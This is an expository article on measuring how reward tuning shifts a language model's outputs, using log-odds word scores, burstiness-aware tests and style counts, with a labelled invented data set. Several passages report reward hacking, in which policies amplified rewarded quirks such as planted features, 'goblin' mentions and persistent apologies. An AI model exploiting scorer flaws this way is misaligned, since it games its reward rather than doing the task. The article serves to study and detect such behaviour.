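# Word Counts, Topic Models and Clustering as Baselines for Describing How Tuning Changes a Language Model's Outputs

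## Comparing what a model writes before and after tuning

A language model continues a text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This further training changes the model's style as well as its usefulness. Its answers may become longer, break into bullet lists or repeatedly begin with the same word. To find out what the training changed, researchers can give the same questions to the models from before and after it and compare the answers. This requires no access to the inside of either model, and simple methods of counting and grouping can handle much of the comparison.

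### Policies, reward models and overoptimization

The term *policy* comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Here it means a language model considered as a system that responds to prompts and can be trained with rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, so the same policy can give different answers to the same question.

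A *reward model* is a second learned model that rates a response to a prompt with a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used one in a three-step method that became standard. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked different model answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses earned higher ratings.

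*Tuning* against a reward model refers to this last step. The *starting policy* is the model just before the tuning under study, and the *tuned policy* is the model afterwards. A *shift* is a systematic difference between their responses to the same prompts.

A reward model's score only estimates what people want. *Overoptimization* is tuning so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with human raters would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against the smaller ones and tracked both scores. The large model's score rose and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

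An error in a scorer does damage when it favours a particular kind of response that the policy can learn to produce more often. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), goes too far in stating as a rule that too much training with a flawed scorer eventually lowers quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward model that rates every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing by its ratings does no harm.

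### Why auditors look at the writing

An error of that kind tends to leave traces in the text. Suppose a developer tunes a policy for high reward and subtracts a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal outcome has an exact form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

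Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ its reward, and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two responses are identical except that one opens with "Certainly", and the reward model scores that one 0.5 higher. With $\beta = 0.25$, tuning multiplies the odds of the "Certainly" version relative to the plain one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A small difference in reward can therefore make a phrase much more common in the responses. Actual training may not reach this ideal, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the realized change also depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how reward varies across responses.

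OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company's researchers compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the data sets they checked. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologized persistently, and training collapsed.

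In both cases the researchers started with a habit and looked for its cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted the flaw themselves. They added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. They tested the four features on two sets of tasks, and in six of the eight runs the policy took up the rewarded habit. In the other two, they suspect, the feature was too rare in the policy's responses for training to reinforce it. The formula above makes this plausible, because it multiplies the starting probability, and a probability close to zero changes little when multiplied. A reward model can therefore have a flaw that never shows in the tuned policy's writing. A new habit is not always a sign of a flaw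 either, because some of what a reward model favours is what people wanted.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Many comparisons call their "before" model the base model, but the phrase has two meanings. Lambert uses it for a model that has only been pretrained to predict the next piece of text. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use it for the model from which a particular round of training began, and their base models were already chatbots. In the recipe of Ouyang and colleagues, raw GPT-3 is the base model in the first sense, and the version trained to imitate contractors' answers is the base model for reward tuning in the second sense.

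The choice of "before" model affects how to interpret a difference in outputs. Lambert gives the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a base Llama 3.1 model, which continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then fragments of web text. Tülu 3, a fully trained related model, answers in two sentences and stops. The largest difference is that only Tülu 3's text is an answer, and the comparison doesn't show which stage of training caused this.

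Lambert also shows a closer comparison, between a Tülu 3 model trained on sample answers and the same model after tuning directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When asked to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, both give similar information. The earlier model writes four paragraphs of prose, while the later one writes numbered points with bold headings, followed by lists of applications and challenges. Here we can attribute the formatting to the preference stage with some confidence.

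Researchers cannot always get the closer comparison. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked whether learning from human preferences makes models overuse words such as "nuanced". They compared a raw Llama 3.2 model with its released chat version, and acknowledge that the two also differ by instruction training, preparation for using tools and safety work. They argue that none of these is known to cause word overuse. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the data, since word counts alone cannot show which part of the training caused any overuse.

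### The same prompts for both policies

In the standard design, researchers give each prompt to the model before and after tuning and store the two responses as a pair. Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and collected one response to each prompt from each model. They capped responses at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and set aside another 500 prompts to check whether their findings held on new prompts.

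Pairing helps because prompts vary so much. A question about bread brings "flour" into the answer whichever policy writes it, and a request for a packing list brings a list. If each policy answered different prompts, some of the apparent shift would be a difference between the questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the situation to an exam. A student who scores 60% on last year's paper may only have had easier questions than one who scores 50% on this year's, whereas the same gap on a single paper means more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two policies' values on a prompt, such as their counts of exclamation marks, and let $n$ be the number of prompts. Then the variance of the average difference is

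$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A} - \bar{B}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when the same prompts raise both values, and an analysis that ignores the pairing omits the covariance term. If the two policies' values have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, including this term halves the variance of the average difference.

Both policies also need the same sampling settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next piece of text. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove randomness, because this changes the behaviour under study and can make results noisier. In an example with true-or-false questions, it triples the smallest achievable variance in scores, from 1/12 to 1/4. A length cap also needs some thought, because it hides the text that a policy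 with longer outputs would have produced after the cut.

Drawing several responses to each prompt is a better way to handle randomness. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, one of whom called it "a huge problem" that a single output of one model could equally have come from another. Wang studied this randomness in test scores and found that, in paired comparisons, redrawing the answers usually caused more noise than the choice of questions did, so averaging over repeated answers made the results considerably more precise. Averaging should also work for counts of words and lists, though Wang did not test those. Drawing more responses does not make up for a narrow set of prompts.

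### What the prompts leave out

A comparison can only find changes that its prompts bring out. According to OpenAI, the "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without the setting. An auditor who sampled only prompts without that setting would have seen far fewer mentions and might have missed the habit.

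Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on a model that had learned in training to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption. The methods instead reported shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training. When the researchers went back to the responses, they found that the model had never stated the assumption and that few of the WildChat prompts gave it an opportunity to. *PromptSplit* (2026) makes the related point that two models may differ only on certain categories of prompt, which a single overall score can obscure. An auditor who suspects a particular change can choose prompts to test for it, but the result may hold only for those prompts.

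### Detecting, naming and measuring

Comparing two sets of texts involves three jobs, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

*Detecting* a shift means establishing that the two sets of responses differ by more than chance. A program trained to predict which policy wrote a response can establish this if its predictions are accurate on responses outside its training data. Those predictions may not show which differences between the sets they are based on.

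*Naming* the shift means proposing a description, or *hypothesis*, such as "the tuned policy uses more tables". This is difficult because text, as Reif and colleagues put it, has no agreed units of variation. For example, two methods used by Kempf and colleagues described the same change in a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at different levels. One reported that the model used tables to organize information, and the other reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text.

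To *measure* how large the shift was, Kempf and colleagues counted tables directly and found them in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's. For hypotheses that were hard to test by counting, they used a *judge*, a language model that checks whether a hypothesis holds for a given pair of responses. They distinguished frequency, the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies, from accuracy, how often it identifies the right model among those pairs. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave unethical or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. This was a serious change, but it applied to so few pairs that it would hardly move an average.

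It is also possible to measure how much a model has changed without naming what changed. Gao and colleagues track the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and initial policies, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They warn that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while barely affecting the divergence, and that changes unrelated to reward can increase it.

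### The cheap methods and the describer

Four cheap methods approach these jobs from the texts alone:

- Word-frequency ratios compare how often each word occurs in the two sets, usually through the *log-odds ratio*, the logarithm of the word's odds in one set divided by its odds in the other.
- *Style counts* tally surface features fixed in advance, such as bullet lists, emoji, opening words or sentence length.
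- A *topic model* treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words, so that an analyst can ask which topics grew.
- Clustering begins by turning each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then looks for groups that one policy fills more than the other.

A more expensive alternative is a *describer*, a language model prompted to describe in words how two sets of texts differ. *Search Arena* (2025), for instance, prompts the model to list the top three differences in bullet points.

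A *baseline* is a simple method that a more elaborate one must outperform to be worth using. Which method counts as the baseline depends on the comparison. The simple baseline in the title of Kempf and colleagues' paper is a pipeline built on a describer, and it is compared with a method that uses *sparse-autoencoder features*, thousands of learned dimensions that are mostly zero for any given text and often have a short verbal label. When the describer is the more elaborate method, word counts and style counts are the baseline. These counts can also be used to check a describer's claims, and anyone can rerun them. If a describer proposes that the tuned policy uses more tables, a few lines of code can count the tables in outputs from before and after tuning.

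### An invented data set

The data set below is invented, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easier to follow. An auditor gives the same 1,000 prompts to a starting policy and a tuned policy, with the same settings, and keeps one response to each prompt from each policy.

| Invented data | Starting policy | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Words in total | 200,000 | 300,000 |
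| Occurrences of "certainly" | 40 | 600 |
| Occurrences of "radar" | 1 | 30 |
| Exclamation marks | 400 | 600 |
| Responses with a bullet list | 180 | 640 |
| Responses with emoji | 5 | 120 |

The average response has grown from 200 words to 300, so equal counts in the two columns would not mean equal rates. The number of exclamation marks, for example, has risen by half, but their rate is two per thousand words in both sets. Tuning has probably raised the rate of "certainly", since Lambert lists an opening "Certainly!" among the common signs of overoptimization in early chat models.

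All 30 uses of "radar" by the tuned policy fall in two responses. Something similar happened in a real study, where Juzek and Ward had a raw Llama model and its chat version continue the first halves of medical abstracts. "Radar" was among the words whose use increased most from the raw model to the chat version, by about 2,590%. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and the chat version repeated the word in its continuations while the raw model did not.

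Pairing the responses by prompt shows how bullet list use differs on individual prompts, which the two totals don't show. Both responses contain a list on 150 prompts, only the starting policy's response does on 30, only the tuned policy's does on 490, and neither does on 330.

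## Finding overused words with log-odds ratios

In the invented data, the counts of "certainly" and "radar" both rose steeply, but only "certainly" reflects a habit. Real data contains tens of thousands of words, so an auditor needs a score that ranks habitual words near the top. Because the ranked list covers the whole vocabulary, the auditor can find a word like "goblin" without suspecting it in advance.

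### Why simple scores mislead

The simplest score is a word's share of the tuned policy's text minus its share of the starting policy's text, but this favours common words. "Certainly" went from 0.02% of all words to 0.20%, a gain of 0.18 percentage points. Suppose that "the" went from 5.0% to 5.2% (10,000 occurrences to 15,600, because the tuned policy's text is longer). Its gain of 0.20 points would be larger, though no reader would notice it.

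Dividing one share by the other has the opposite fault. The rate of "certainly" rose tenfold and the rate of "radar" twentyfold, so "radar" ranks first, but only because the starting policy happened to use it just once. The logarithm of the odds ratio gives the same order, with 3.00 for "radar" and 2.30 for "certainly".

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) used both scores on 14.4 million biomedical abstracts, comparing each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from earlier years. "Delves" stood out on the ratio, at 28 times its expected frequency. "Potential" stood out on the difference, because the share of abstracts containing it was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. Keeping two lists works well with over a million abstracts a year, but chance affects both much more when there are only a thousand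 responses per policy.

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows how simple measures of overuse can pick out uninformative words, using speeches about abortion in the United States Senate. When words were ranked by the difference in their shares of each party's speech, the top Democratic words included "to", "my" and "for", and the top Republican words included "the" and "of". Ranking by the ratio of odds picked out "baby", an informative word that Republicans had 5.4 times the odds of saying, but it ranked "April" higher, at 7.4 times.

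Analysts often handle common words by deleting a "stop list" of grammatical words before counting. Monroe and colleagues object that such a list would delete "her", which matters in a debate on abortion, and would keep "Senate", which ranked as a Democratic word only because senators say it so often. In an audit, a stop list could hide signs that a policy has learned to refuse more requests, because such a policy will probably write "I" and "not" more often, and typical stop lists include both. For rare words, analysts usually set a minimum count, but the words that barely clear it then produce the most extreme ratios.

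### The method of Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn

Their solution estimates how uncertain each word's log-odds ratio is and divides by that uncertainty. It starts from a model in which each policy writes by drawing words independently from a bag. Let $y_w^T$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in the tuned policy's responses and $n^T$ the total number of words there, and let $y_w^S$ and $n^S$ be the same quantities for the starting policy. Writing $\mathbf{y}^T$ and $\mathbf{y}^S$ for the full lists of counts, the model is

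$$\mathbf{y}^T \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(n^T, \boldsymbol{\pi}^T), \qquad \mathbf{y}^S \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(n^S, \boldsymbol{\pi}^S)$$

Here $\pi_w^T$ is the unknown probability that any one word from the tuned policy is $w$, and $\pi_w^S$ is the same probability for the starting policy. The odds of the word are $\pi_w/(1-\pi_w)$, and the quantity to estimate is $\delta_w$, the difference between the two log-odds. Zero means no change. With natural logarithms, 2.3 means that the odds rose tenfold and −2.3 that they fell to a tenth.

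The estimate also needs a *prior*, a statement of what the analyst expects before seeing the counts. Monroe and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It has one parameter $\alpha_w$ for each word, and these parameters act like counts from a piece of imaginary text that the analyst adds to both sides. Their sum, $\alpha_0$, is the length of the imaginary text. The smoothed difference is then

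$$\hat\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^T+\alpha_w}{n^T+\alpha_0-y_w^T-\alpha_w} \;-\; \log\frac{y_w^S+\alpha_w}{n^S+\alpha_0-y_w^S-\alpha_w}$$

Its variance is approximately

$$\sigma^2(\hat\delta_w) \approx \frac{1}{y_w^T+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y_w^S+\alpha_w}$$

and the score for ranking is the *z-score*, the difference divided by its standard deviation:

$$z_w = \frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(\hat\delta_w)}}$$

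The variance formula omits two terms that are tiny as long as $w$ is a small part of the text. It also assumes that the real counts are well above the imaginary ones. The usual threshold is 1.96 because, if a word's true rate were the same on both sides and the model were right, its z-score would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

In the Senate speeches the z-scores brought out the framing of the debate, with the baby and the medical procedure on the Republican side and the woman and her right to choose on the Democratic side. Some function words still ranked too high. Monroe and colleagues therefore spread the imaginary text according to how common each word is in general, so that

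$$\alpha_w = \alpha_0\,\frac{y_w}{n}$$

where $y_w$ is the word's count in a larger body of text and $n$ the length of that text. They call this an informative prior. In the Republican top twenty it replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" with words such as "infant", "brutal" and "brain".

### The invented data, worked through

Take a prior worth 10,000 words on each side, spread by the pooled frequencies of the two sets. "Certainly" occurs 640 times in 500,000 words, so its $\alpha_w$ is 12.8. "Radar" occurs 31 times and gets 0.62. For "certainly" the formulas give

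$$\hat\delta = \log\frac{612.8}{309{,}387.2}-\log\frac{52.8}{209{,}947.2} = 2.06, \qquad \sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{612.8}+\frac{1}{52.8} = 0.0206$$

and a z-score of 14.4. For "radar" the difference is 2.55 and the variance 0.65, nearly all of it from the starting policy's single use. The z-score is 3.2. "Radar" still has the larger estimated change, but "certainly" now ranks far above it.

The analyst chooses the size of the prior, so it's worth checking how much the results depend on it. Each cell below gives the smoothed difference, followed by the z-score.

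| Imaginary words per side | "certainly" | "radar" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30; 14.1 | 3.00; 2.9 | 0.04; 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.06; 14.4 | 2.55; 3.2 | 0.04; 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.18; 13.8 | 1.33; 3.3 | 0.03; 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27; 7.6 | 0.30; 1.8 | 0.01; 1.4 |

A moderate prior shrinks the estimated change in "radar" but hardly affects its z-score, because the imaginary occurrences also lower the variance. The z-score falls below 1.96 only when the prior is twice as long as all the real text, and at that size the variance formula is only a rough guide. Most of the gain over a raw ratio therefore comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

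Published studies choose the prior differently. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which compares the feedback that language models give on student essays under different prompts, builds it from the pooled counts of the two sets, as in the example above. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) adds the same small constant for every word. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses a separate background sample of 10,000 prompts from real chats. Pooled counts are better in one respect for comparing two policies, because they make the imaginary text resemble chatbot answers, whereas people's prompts contain few of the phrases that chatbots favour. Monroe and colleagues point out that a prior built from the data under study uses those data twice, though nearly all of their own prior came from speeches on other topics.

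With the 10,000-word prior, "the" and "radar" have the same z-score, even though the estimated rise is 4% and quite precise for "the" but thirteenfold and very uncertain for "radar". A z-score measures the strength of the evidence for a change and is a poor guide to the size of the change. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, recommends using significance only to filter the list and then ordering the remaining words by the size of the change. This puts "the" at the bottom, but it also puts "radar" back at the top, so the significance filter has to be sound.

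### When one response repeats a word

"Radar" passes the 1.96 threshold because the statistical model assumes that the tuned policy's 30 uses of the word are independent. But two responses were about radar, and a response about radar keeps repeating the word. Linguists call this tendency *burstiness*.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example from a collection of British fiction, in which male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. A chi-square test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gives a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that such a gap would almost never arise by chance if the words were independent. But all 408 of the men's uses are in a single text. Three tests that treat whole texts as the independent units give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

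To check how common the problem is, they randomly assigned 200 fiction texts to each of two groups, 500 times. Random groups have no systematic difference, so a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of the repetitions, below 0.10 in 10%, and so on. The chi-square test did not follow this pattern for 57.6% of the 3,302 words they examined. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly redraws whole texts, failed for 3.6%, all of them infrequent words concentrated in few texts. Chatbot responses are much shorter than the samples in that collection, so they have less room for repetition, but the "radar" example needs only fifteen uses in each of two responses.

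The easiest remedy is to count the responses that contain the word. "Radar" then appears in 2 of 1,000 responses on one side and 1 of 1,000 on the other. The log-odds ratio is 0.69, its standard deviation is 1.22 and the z-score is 0.6, so the word drops off the list. For a word that appears in a large share of responses, the variance must also include the two omitted terms.

Counting responses introduces a different bias, because a longer response has more chances to contain any given word. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, avoids this by recording only whether the word occurs in a twelve-token window of each text. That suited his data, which were halves of single sentences, but a window that short would miss most of an answer of several hundred words.

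Mildenberger keeps the word counts but changes the test to one that shuffles the labels marking which set each document belongs to, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a score at least as extreme as the real one. With paired responses, a natural version randomly swaps the two labels within each prompt. Each of the two radar-heavy responses then keeps its "tuned" label half the time, so both keep it in a quarter of the shuffles. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the tuned policy's favour one time in four. The test assumes that documents on one side are not systematically longer than those on the other. In the invented data, one side's documents are 50% longer, which would make the p-values approximate.

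Another approach is to build burstiness into the model. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) describes a Dirichlet-multinomial model in which every document has its own word probabilities, so a word can be frequent in one document and absent from the next. Monroe and colleagues also use a Dirichlet distribution, but they assume a single set of word probabilities for everything a party says.

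### Testing thousands of words

In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, about 500 would pass the 1.96 threshold even if tuning had changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positives at 5%, each word must reach a p-value of 0.000005, or a z-score of about 4.6.

This stricter threshold would remove "radar", but only by luck. If each of the two responses had used the word 40 times, its z-score would have been 4.9, high enough to pass. Mildenberger points out that no single stricter threshold can fix a test that ignores burstiness, because the size of the error differs from word to word. His shuffling test can be combined with the correction, but it then needs many shuffles. The smallest two-sided p-value that $N$ shuffles can produce is $2/(N+1)$, so correcting for 10,000 words requires about 400,000 shuffles.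 He suggests a short run on all words, followed by a long run on those that still look promising.

A minimum count is no substitute either. *Marked Pedagogies* keeps words that occur at least 30 times and have a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. "Radar", with 31 occurrences and a z-score of 3.2, would meet both conditions.

Repeating the comparison on different prompts is a good defence against words that score highly because of a couple of odd prompts. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* computes z-scores separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower of the two, so a word must score highly on both to rank highly. An auditor could do the same by splitting the prompts into two halves, though both halves would share any peculiarities of the collection.

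Monroe and colleagues also offer a variant for analysts who mainly want a short list of words. It replaces the Dirichlet prior with a Laplace prior, which sets most of the differences to exactly zero. On Senate speeches congratulating sports teams, where nobody expects a partisan difference, it left only a handful of words, with very small scores. The variant takes considerably more computation, and the analyst still has to choose the strength of the prior.

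### Phrases and positions

The same formulas work for anything an analyst can count. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) applies them to two-word phrases in 145,090 texts from several language models, comparing each model with all the others. The top phrases for GLM-4-32B include "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", which show the model's style more clearly than "beautifully" and "deeply" would alone. The top phrase for gpt-oss-20b is "merkle root", a term from cryptography, and the paper notes that this model's phrases reflect topic as well as style. Giving both policies the same prompts reduces the influence of topic but doesn't remove it, as "radar" shows. Phrases also have smaller counts than single words.

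A word's position can matter as much as the word itself. At the start of a response, "certainly" is a habitual way of addressing the user, while in the middle of a paragraph it is an ordinary adverb. Counting only the first word of each response gives exactly one count per response, so neither length nor repetition can distort the result. In the invented data, this would also show how many of the 600 uses of "certainly" are openers.

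*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examines where the word "wait" appears in the sentences of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained OLMo-3 model, the rate of "wait" grew about two and a half times, but the share of uses that opened a sentence barely changed, from 89.6% to 89.4%. Tuning had amplified a pattern already present in the starting model. In another version of OLMo-3, where reinforcement learning began from a model already trained on sample answers and preferences, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. The same kind of training can therefore make a word prominent on one word list and hardly change it on another, depending on the starting model.

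### "Nuanced" and the preferences of raters

Juzek and Ward's study of Llama is a useful test of the limits of word lists, because they followed their list with an experiment on human raters. They had two models continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in general use. The raw model, Llama 3.2-3B Base, wrote 2.3 million words, and the chat version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, wrote 2.2 million. A tagging program reduced words to their dictionary forms and marked their parts of speech, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together. They also had GPT-4o remove commentary such as "Certainly, here is ...". That was sensible in a study of scientific prose, but in an audit of chat responses it would delete some of the clearest habits.

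They kept the differences that passed a chi-square test and ranked the words by percentage increase. "Nuanced" came first, up 8,342%, from 0.6 occurrences per million words to 51.4. In a text of this size, 0.6 per million is about one occurrence, so if the Base model had used the word twice, the increase would have been about half as large. The percentage is a raw ratio, so it has the weakness with rare words described above. A z-score would rank "underscore", which went from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, well ahead of "nuanced", because its smaller percentage increase is based on more occurrences.

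"Radar" came seventh. Juzek and Ward call it a likely artefact of their sample size and suggest using more text. The top twenty also includes "theanine", a compound found in tea, which also looks like it came from the topic of a few abstracts. Counting how many continuations contain each word, instead of how many times the word occurs, would probably have pushed both down the list with no extra work.

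Their comparison with human writing is stronger. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the Base model did, and it used 813 of these significantly more often than they appear in the real second halves of the abstracts. So the list is not just made up of words that the Base model avoids. The list also contains 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had named as typical of chatbots.

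Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer texts with these words. They had the Instruct model generate 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions outside 90 to 110 words and any that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "realm". They scored the rest by how many words from the list they used, weighted by each word's increase, and chose 30 pairs with a large gap in score. They then recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and asked them which text in each pair they preferred. After Juzek and Ward removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favored the text with more of the listed words.

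Juzek and Ward conclude that raters systematically prefer the listed words, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. Their main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to twenty. As with "radar", repeated observations from one source provide less evidence than the same number from separate sources. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, but that score measures the distance from zero, when no preference would be one half. The implied standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above one half. A slight preference among raters remains plausible, and tuning can amplify it.

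However, the experiment offers the least support for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. When the higher-scoring text in a pair contained "nuanced", raters chose that text only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" has done. They noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and say that it needs further testing.

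Later evidence also weakens Juzek and Ward's case for attributing the words to preference training rather than to the other training that separates Instruct from Base. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories and tested several of the models after each stage of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among all models rose from 0.23 to 0.54 after training on sample answers, before any preference training. Part of that rise comes from the model learning to answer at all, and one-word answers are very different from scientific prose. Still, the result shows that training on sample answers can considerably change a model's choice of words.

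Ready-made lists of "AI words" are a poor shortcut because a list from one family of models could easily miss words that another overuses. Juzek ranked English words by how much more GPT-4.1-mini used them than human writers did. Repeating the procedure with a different random sample gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.96), but the ranking matched those for Anthropic's Claude Haiku (0.85) and Google's Gemini (0.46) less closely.

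### What a word list leaves out

All these methods discard word order, except for the little that phrases or positions preserve. "The plan is safe, not risky" and "the plan is risky, not safe" have identical word counts. If "harmful" becomes more common after tuning, the model may be warning people about harm, refusing requests or describing something harmful with approval.

Counts also ignore meaning. Tagging parts of speech separates the noun "patient" from the adjective, but it can't separate a river bank from a savings bank. In audits, it is probably more common that several words share one meaning. A policy that has learned to stress the importance of everything may use "crucial", "vital", "essential" and "key" more often without any single word reaching the threshold.

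Many of the changes that tuning makes are structural, and word counts can miss them. Juzek excludes punctuation from his counts, which suits his purpose, but the same choice would hide an increase in tables or bullet points. Other structures consist entirely of ordinary words, such as the pattern "not X, but Y", which chatbots overuse. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses this pattern. Neither "not" nor "but" would stand out on a word list, and the words in between vary. The paper suggests that learning from human feedback is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that it compared chatbots only with human writers and not with their own base models.

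*Not X, but When* (2026) counted the same construction in Mandarin text from twelve versions of openly available models, taken after pretraining, after training on sample answers and, for two model families, after preference training. The highest rate among them, including the preference-trained versions, was 1.41 per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 in commercial models. So preference training does not always lead to frequent use of the construction, and the cause of the higher rates in commercial models remains unknown. To make these counts, the researchers had to know which pattern to look for.

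Tone is even harder to infer from overused phrases. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* uses two-word phrases to attribute "effusive affirmation" to GLM-4 and "dismissive directness" to Gemma-4, whose top phrases include "stop trying" and "just fancy". These labels are interpretations of short fragments, and "stop trying" could equally come from kind advice to someone who is exhausted. The auditor has to read the responses that contain the phrase to find out how it was used.

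## Counting openers, lists, emoji and other marks of style

A style count turns each response into a number by a rule that the auditor fixes in advance. The number may be the count of headings, the average sentence length, or 1 if the response contains a bullet list and 0 if it doesn't. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write such a rule as a function $\phi(x,y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Including the prompt is useful because a bullet list means little when the user asked for one. Style counts can measure structural changes that word lists miss, but only if the rule matches the feature the auditor means to measure.

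### Writing the rule

Researchers define even simple features differently. Suppose a response has one phrase in bold, "very important point". In Markdown, the plain-text notation that chatbots use for formatting, the phrase has two asterisks on each side. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report the share of responses with any bold text, so this response counts as 1. When they correct a reward model's bias toward bold text, they count bold words instead, which gives 3. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the pairs of asterisks, which gives 2. If tuning made a language model bold whole sentences instead of single words, only the count of bold words would rise.

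Simple rules also make mistakes, as these examples show.

| Feature | Simple rule | Counts by mistake | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet list | A line starts with a hyphen, asterisk or dot, then a space | A negative number typed as "- 5"; dialogue that opens with a dash | A list that runs along a single line |
| Heading | A line starts with one to six # signs, then a space | Comments in Python code | A bold phrase alone on a line |
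| Emoji | The text has a character that Unicode classes as an emoji | Ordinary digits and the © sign; emoji copied from the prompt | Typed faces such as ":-)" |
| Formulaic opener | The first word is "Certainly" | A direct answer to a yes-or-no question | "Sure!" and "Of course!" |

Most of these mistakes are easy to fix. The auditor can delete code blocks before counting, require at least two bullet lines in a row, exclude digits from the emoji count, and ignore any emoji that also appears in the prompt. Some features can be counted by matching a single character. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) counts only the Unicode character U+2014, which is unambiguous but excludes dashes typed as two hyphens.

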